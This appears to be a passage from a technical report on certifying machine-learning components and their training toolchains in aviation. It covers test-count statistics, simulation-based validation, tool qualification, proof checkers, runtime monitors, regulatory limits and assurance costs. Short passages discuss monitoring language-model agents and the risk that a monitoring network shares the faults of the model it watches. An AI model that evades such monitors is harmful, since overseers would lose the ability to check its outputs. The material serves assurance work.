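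EASA told Asia-Pacific regulators in September 2026 that a learned model's behaviour cannot be separated from the data and the learning process behind it. The 2021 joint report by EASA and Daedalean, quoted in Aviation Today (2021), similarly stated that, unlike in compilation, the whole training process influences the output, down to the specialised hardware. If that is right, an applicant needs a good reason to ignore the training software. The usual reason is that tests of the finished model will catch any faults it introduced.

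### How many clean tests a claim needs

Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of inputs. The chance that it passes n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the largest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence:

p ≈ 3 / n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A claim of at most one failure in 100,000 therefore needs about 300,000 trials without a failure. Each trial also needs a known right answer. If a person needs a minute to label a picture, 300,000 pictures take 5,000 hours, or about three years of one person's work.

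The runway detector may fail in at most 1 in 10,000 approaches, so the team needs 30,000 approaches without a failure to show this with 95% confidence. Its test set has 3,488 images from only nine flights, and images from the same landing are far from independent because they share the same runway, weather and light. If each flight contained one approach and the detector handled all nine perfectly, the team could only be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than about 28% of approaches.

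Xwing's cargo airline flew more than 400 flights a week in 2023. If every one of them tested the detector in the background, the fleet would need 75 weeks to collect the evidence. Durand and colleagues' example hazard analysis also lists functions at higher levels, and the same arithmetic shows what their limits would demand of a learned component:

| Function and level | Permitted failures | Clean approaches needed | Time at 400 flights a week |
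|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting the runway, DAL C | 1 in 10,000 approaches | 30,000 | 1.4 years |
| Providing the aircraft's position, DAL B | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | About 1,400 years |
| Providing the aircraft's attitude, DAL A | 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | About 144,000 years |

Good models can also fail such a test. A detector ten times better than required, with one failure in 100,000 approaches, has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 30,000. The team could plan to allow one failure, but would then need about 47,000 approaches. Changing the weights after a failure restarts the count.

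Durand and colleagues avoid these numbers with simulation. Their algorithm, Bayesian safety validation, describes each approach by a few parameters, such as the distance to the runway and the glide slope angle. It runs the detector on simulated images, fits a simple statistical model of where the detector fails, and chooses the next image to improve that model the most. In their example, they stopped after 33 rounds and estimated a failure rate of 5.8 in 1,000, 58 times the limit. They stopped early to show what a team could do next, such as switching the detector on only within two nautical miles of the runway.

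This method finds weak regions with very little testing, but the accuracy of its estimate is limited by the simulator and the chosen parameters. If a particular pattern of pixel values triggers a miscompilation, the error may be unrelated to distance or glide slope, and the statistical model would then not direct tests toward it.

### Faults that tests rarely trigger

If a fault in the toolchain shows up on one input in a million, the chance of seeing it in 10,000 tests is

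1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1%

The fault would probably appear in service much sooner than in testing. At ten images a second, a one-minute approach has 600 images, so 400 approaches a week produce 240,000. The fault would occur about once a month across the fleet. If one wrong image were enough to spoil an approach, the fault alone would cause failures at six times the permitted rate.

Clean tests barely change the probability that a compiler contains a very rare fault. Suppose engineers think there is a 10% chance that the compiler has a fault that affects one input in a million. After 10,000 clean tests, Bayes' rule puts the chance at 9.9%. For a fault that affects one input in 1,000, the same tests would cut the chance from 10% to about 1 in 200,000.

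So tests of the product are excellent at finding common faults but nearly useless against very rare ones. Evidence about rare faults has to come from other sources, such as a proof, a review of the tool's code, a record of its known bugs or tests aimed at its special cases. An engineer would gather most of this evidence to qualify the tool.

Some small networks can be tested on every possible input. If a network takes five numbers and the software rounds each of them to one of 100 levels, it can receive only 10 billion different inputs. At a microsecond each, a computer can try all of them in under three hours, and no statistics are needed. Formal verifiers are programs that can prove a property for a whole range of inputs without rounding them. Researchers have applied these verifiers to the networks of ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision avoidance system. Durand and colleagues rejected formal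 verifiers for the runway detector because they are slow and handle only small networks of simple types.

### What a qualified training tool would add

Even a fully correct training framework can produce a network that fails, because its users may have asked for the wrong thing. Suppose one training picture in 1,000 shows a snow-covered runway. Training lowers the average error over all the pictures, so a network that misses every snow-covered runway loses only 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. An aircraft using that network couldn't find the runway in snow, even though every tool worked correctly.

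Qualifying the framework therefore can't replace tests of the model, because it can rule out only one class of causes. The published incidents suggest that software outside the framework is at least as likely to do damage. The end-of-reply token missing from GLM-5.3-Flash's training mask and the badly drawn boxes around the airport signs both came from the data pipeline. In Anthropic's training runs, the reward code read text it should not have had access to.

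The pace of releases is a practical objection to qualifying the tools. PyTorch now publishes a new minor version roughly every three months. If a team took nine months to qualify one, three newer versions would be out by the time it finished. Aviation suppliers are used to freezing their tools for years, so this would not stop a small project. A team that trains a language model would find it much harder to stay on an old version, because it needs support for new chips and model designs.

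The case for qualification is strongest for data scripts, which are short enough to specify and test. For a training framework, a team can gather evidence on the 50 or so operations it uses without claiming TQL-3 for the whole package. This evidence can come from gradient checks, replay and comparing results from one chip with results from many. Such checks can earn formal credit under DO-330 only if they meet its objectives, but they still support a claim in an assurance case.

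*Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* shows that verifying outputs also adds work that is easy to overlook. Its workflow borrows from DO-331, the supplement to DO-178C on model-based development, which lets engineers run a model of the design and use the results as evidence. An applicant can treat the trained network as such a model and test it to meet most of the objectives for checking the detailed design. But the applicant must then meet extra objectives for verifying that the test data are correct and complete.

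### Qualifying a small checker instead

Some tools can produce evidence that a much simpler program can check. Wagner, Cofer and colleagues explored this in a 2017 report for NASA on model checkers, which search a design for ways to reach a forbidden state. A model checker is large and complicated, but it can write out a proof of each claim it makes, called a proof certificate, and a small separate program can verify the proof. Qualifying the small program removes the need to qualify the model checker.

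In *Qualification of a Model Checker for Avionics Software Verification*, Wagner, Mebsout and colleagues tried both routes on the model checker Kind 2. In one case study, they produced a qualification package for Kind 2. In the other, they showed that it was feasible to verify Kind 2's certificates with a qualified proof checker instead.

Checking a tool's output with a certificate suits converters and ML compilers, which rewrite one calculation into another. A compiler could record each rewrite it makes and the algebraic rule behind it, and a short program could check the list. For training, a developer can prove, with a great deal of computation, that the weights came from a stated procedure, but there is no certificate to show that the weights are good.

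The nuclear industry combines output verification with trusted tools. Berard and Kreckel describe a broad consensus among regulators that engineers must verify the output of each toolchain stage by diverse techniques, and that each stage must also come with convincing evidence that it preserves the meaning of its input. The finished system is tested as well. A 1984 method for checking generated code had engineers reconstruct the specification from the code by hand, which was tedious even for tiny programs. Framatome's checker does this automatically.

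The benefit is that evidence gathered early remains valid later. Framatome's engineers simulate and model-check the diagrams, and if the translation is trustworthy, the results also hold for the machine code. The runway team's 30,000 simulated approaches produce 18 million images. At 100 milliseconds per image, one onboard computer would need three weeks to process them for each version of the network, whereas a rack of data-centre GPUs could finish much sooner. A team that has checked the conversion thoroughly can do most of its testing on the GPUs.

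### Containing the model

A runtime monitor is ordinary software that blocks implausible outputs. In Xwing's design, the system discards detections with a confidence score below 0.7. A health monitor then checks whether the runway is the expected one, whether its four corners form a plausible shape and whether the aircraft's position has suddenly jumped. Other software compares the result with satellite navigation and the airport's landing beam. Developers can assure all of these checks under DO-178C in the normal way, and the checks work whether the error came from the data, the framework or a faulty chip.

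If the illustrative failure rate of 5.8 in 1,000 consisted entirely of wrong positions, the monitor would have to catch 98.3% of them to reduce the rate to 1 in 10,000. To prove this by experiment, the monitor would have to catch every one of at least 174 failures. At the detector's own failure rate, the team would need 30,000 approaches (174 / 0.0058) to collect that many, the same number as before. A monitor therefore saves testing only if engineers can provoke failures on purpose, or if the monitor is simple enough for them to prove what it will reject.

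The two parts also have to fail for different reasons. If the detector fails in 1 approach in 1,000, the monitor misses 1 wrong output in 1,000, and these failures are independent, the combination fails once in a million approaches. But if a tenth of the detector's failures happen in low sun that makes the monitor miss them too, the rate is 1 in 10,000. Satellite navigation is a good independent source because it doesn't use the camera.

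A monitor can reject a wrong output but can't correct it. In Xwing's example hazard analysis, the failure that must stay below 1 in 10,000 is "runway not detected", and blocking bad outputs makes that failure more common. A monitor therefore helps only if the aircraft has another way to land or enough height to break off the approach.

EASA doesn't accept containment alone as a reason for less rigour. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, an applicant doesn't get a lower assurance level simply because the learned component is a small part of a larger system. EASA's September paper adds that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, because the human's role must also be workable.

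Monitors for language models work best on actions. Conventional software can block an agent from sending money or deleting files, because those actions go through a short list of commands, but it can't check whether a paragraph of medical advice is wrong. Developers usually check such text with a second neural network, which needs its own assurance and may share the first network's training data, framework and faults.

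### Refusing learned components

The best argument for a ban at DAL A and B comes from the table of clean approaches. Nobody can collect 30 million independent landings for each version of a network, and there is no agreed substitute. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the group writing ED-324, which includes the regulators, could not agree on guidance for these two levels.

A ban makes the toolchain question easy, since a tool can't corrupt a network that is never installed. But keeping a camera off the aircraft can also lead to deaths, if it would have spotted an obstacle that the existing instruments miss. The ban also ignores network size. EASA would refuse a five-input network at DAL B just as it would a giant image model, even if engineers had tested the small network exhaustively and could trust it more easily than many conventional programs. EASA has said it will revisit the limits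 as methods improve, and small networks are a sensible place to start.

### What DARPA is funding

In February 2026 DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, opened a call for research on high-assurance AI under its CLARA program (Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering). The call offers up to $2 million per project, for 15 months and an optional nine more (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program*). DARPA (2026) later moved the planned start to 22 June 2026.

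DARPA's CLARA programme funds new kinds of model that tightly combine machine learning with logical rules. *CLARA* (2026) criticises the industry's habit of attaching small reasoning programs to a large learned model. The programme manager's presentation, *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)* (Grosof, 2026), calls for every answer to come with an automatic proof that a specialist in the subject can follow, and for the system to make no more errors than the best existing methods. In the second phase, the running time of both training and inference should grow no faster than polynomially with the size of the input, which rules out the explosive growth that often makes logical reasoning impractical.

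This is a form of output verification, since the system would give a justification with each answer. But a valid proof can reach a false conclusion if one of its premises is false. Suppose a neural network reads two handwritten digits and a set of rules adds them. If the digits are 3 and 5 and the network reads the 3 as an 8, the system can give a valid proof that the sum is 13, when the correct sum is 8.

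The call is only indirectly relevant to the toolchain. It funds open-source software for training and inference, and a library that joins the teams' systems. Anyone who used these in a safety-critical product would have to assure them. The targets Grosof presented cover the answers, the range of methods combined and the computing time, but not the correctness of compilers, frameworks or chips.

### What the assurance costs

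Few figures have been published for the effort of qualifying a tool at each TQL. An older research report for the FAA collected data on tool qualification efforts, but it dates from the years of DO-178B, before DO-330 introduced the five levels. Vendors sell ready-made qualification packages for compilers and test tools, but they generally quote prices on request, and those prices don't measure the effort involved. No developer appears to have announced a qualification of PyTorch at TQL-3 or TQL-4, so any figure for that would be a guess.

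DO-178C sets 26 objectives at DAL D, 62 at DAL C, 69 at DAL B and 71 at DAL A, which gives a rough idea of where effort jumps. Most of the increase comes between D and C, which is why the sign reader's developers did the extra work of building two networks at DAL D. The count understates the effort at the top levels, where independent people must do more of the checks.

Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for three aircraft and avionics manufacturers, warn that separate European and American approvals would raise costs "dramatically" and might make learned functions uneconomic, but they give no figures. Manufacturers would benefit from a single approval, though duplicated work would clearly add some cost.

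In April 2021, the European Commission estimated that the AI Act's requirements would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of an average high-risk system, which was about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. According to the study behind the Commission's assessment, a company without a quality management system would need €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up. These estimates predate the Act's final text and cover compliance in general. They don't include tool qualification, because the Act does not require it.

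The labor needed for proof is the best-documented cost. The team that proved the seL4 operating system kernel correct reported in 2009 that the work took about 20 person-years for 8,700 lines of C, including about nine spent on methods and tools that others could reuse. CompCert's developers estimate that their proof took about six person-years. TensorFlow had more than 9,500 C++ files in 2021. If each held only 200 lines, proving them correct at seL4's pace would take over 4,000 person-years, and much of the code would change long before the proof was finished.

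For slowdowns, the figures mostly come from companies that measured their own systems.

| Item | Published figure | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of a small kernel | About 20 person-years | seL4 team, 2009 |
| Proof of a C compiler | About 6 person-years | CompCert's developers |
| Process to catch leaked reasoning before training | A couple of person-weeks | Redwood Research's guess, 2026 |
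| EU AI Act compliance per average high-risk system | €6,000 to €7,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification | European Commission's estimate, 2021 |
| Deterministic training | Under 0.01% more time per step | ByteDance, 2026 |
| Checksums on all monitored operations in training | 1.61% to 2.35% | ByteDance, 2026 |
| Deterministic inference | 42 seconds instead of 26 in one test | Thinking Machines, 2025 |
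| Research on provable AI systems | Up to $2 million per project | Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2026 |
| Qualification of a training framework | Apparently none | |
| Requalification for each framework release | Apparently none | |

The cost of verification depends heavily on the size of the model. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, the runway-sized job of eight GPUs for a week costs about $4,000, so repeating it on a second machine would cost little. The run on 10,000 GPUs for 90 days costs about $65 million, and repeating it would double that. Row checksums, at 1.61% overhead, would add about $1 million, and replaying a random 1% of the run would add about $650,000.

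The same reasoning applies to a new framework release. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA requires an impact analysis after a change of development environment, to determine which assurance objectives the applicant must reassess. If the runway team retrains with the new release, the computing is cheap, and most of the expense is staff time for rerunning the operation tests, examining the differences, checking the conversion and reviewing the results. A team can automate most of this work, and should do so before the first certification, since it will have to repeat the work each time it changes to a new release. The developer of a large language model can't justify restarting a training run because of a new release, so it has to compare single steps under the old and new versions and accept the remaining risk.

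Deterministic inference takes more extra computing than other kinds of determinism. In Thinking Machines' test, each job took 62% more chip time, which would be a noticeable expense for a company that serves millions of users. Such a company could run a few servers deterministically for testing and use the faster routines on the rest. For the runway detector, which uses one chip and a fixed batch size, determinism adds little or no chip time.

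### Choosing by criticality and model size

For tools whose output can be compared with an exact reference, such as converters, compilers and serving software, checking the output is cheaper than qualifying the tool, whatever the model's size. The choice is harder for data and training tools, where it depends on how rare a failure the team must rule out and whether it can afford to repeat the training.

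A workable rule is to calculate 3/p, where p is the failure rate the product needs. If the team can collect that many independent trials, tests of the deployed model can provide most of the evidence, and the training tools need little more than pinned versions and basic checks. If it can't, it can cover every input by proof or exhaustive testing, add a monitor whose own performance it can prove, or choose a less critical use. Qualifying the training framework won't solve the problem, because a correct framework doesn't make up for missing evidence about the model.

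Even the first step is difficult for a frontier language model. If 300,000 trials produce no harmful answers, they support a claim of at most one harmful answer in 100,000. At that rate, a service with 100 million requests a day could still give 1,000 harmful answers daily. The trials would also have to resemble what users will ask, including users who are trying to cause harm. The table below therefore limits what the model may do instead of relying on tests to show that it is safe. The assignments are a judgement based on these arguments, and a regulator may ask for more.

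| Worst effect of a failure | Small embedded network (few inputs) | Network for camera images (millions of weights) | Frontier language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor, with a person able to ignore the output (about DAL D) | Unqualified tools; test the deployed network on every input if possible | Unqualified tools with pinned versions; compare the deployed network with the checkpoint; test on fresh data | Pinned versions; test through the production system; watch for changes after release |
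| Serious, but other systems can take over (about DAL C) | Exhaustive tests or formal proof; compare the onboard output bit for bit | Verify the conversion; qualify or independently repeat the scoring; repeat training on a second machine; add a conventional monitor; collect about 3/p independent trials | Let conventional software restrict it to a short list of safe actions; run checksums and replay samples during training; keep a person or a qualified system in charge of the decision |
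| Deaths likely (DAL B and A) | Not acceptable to EASA at first; elsewhere, only with proof for every input, a verified conversion and an independent conventional backup | Do not use it for the critical function; it may give advice that a conventional system checks | Do not use it |
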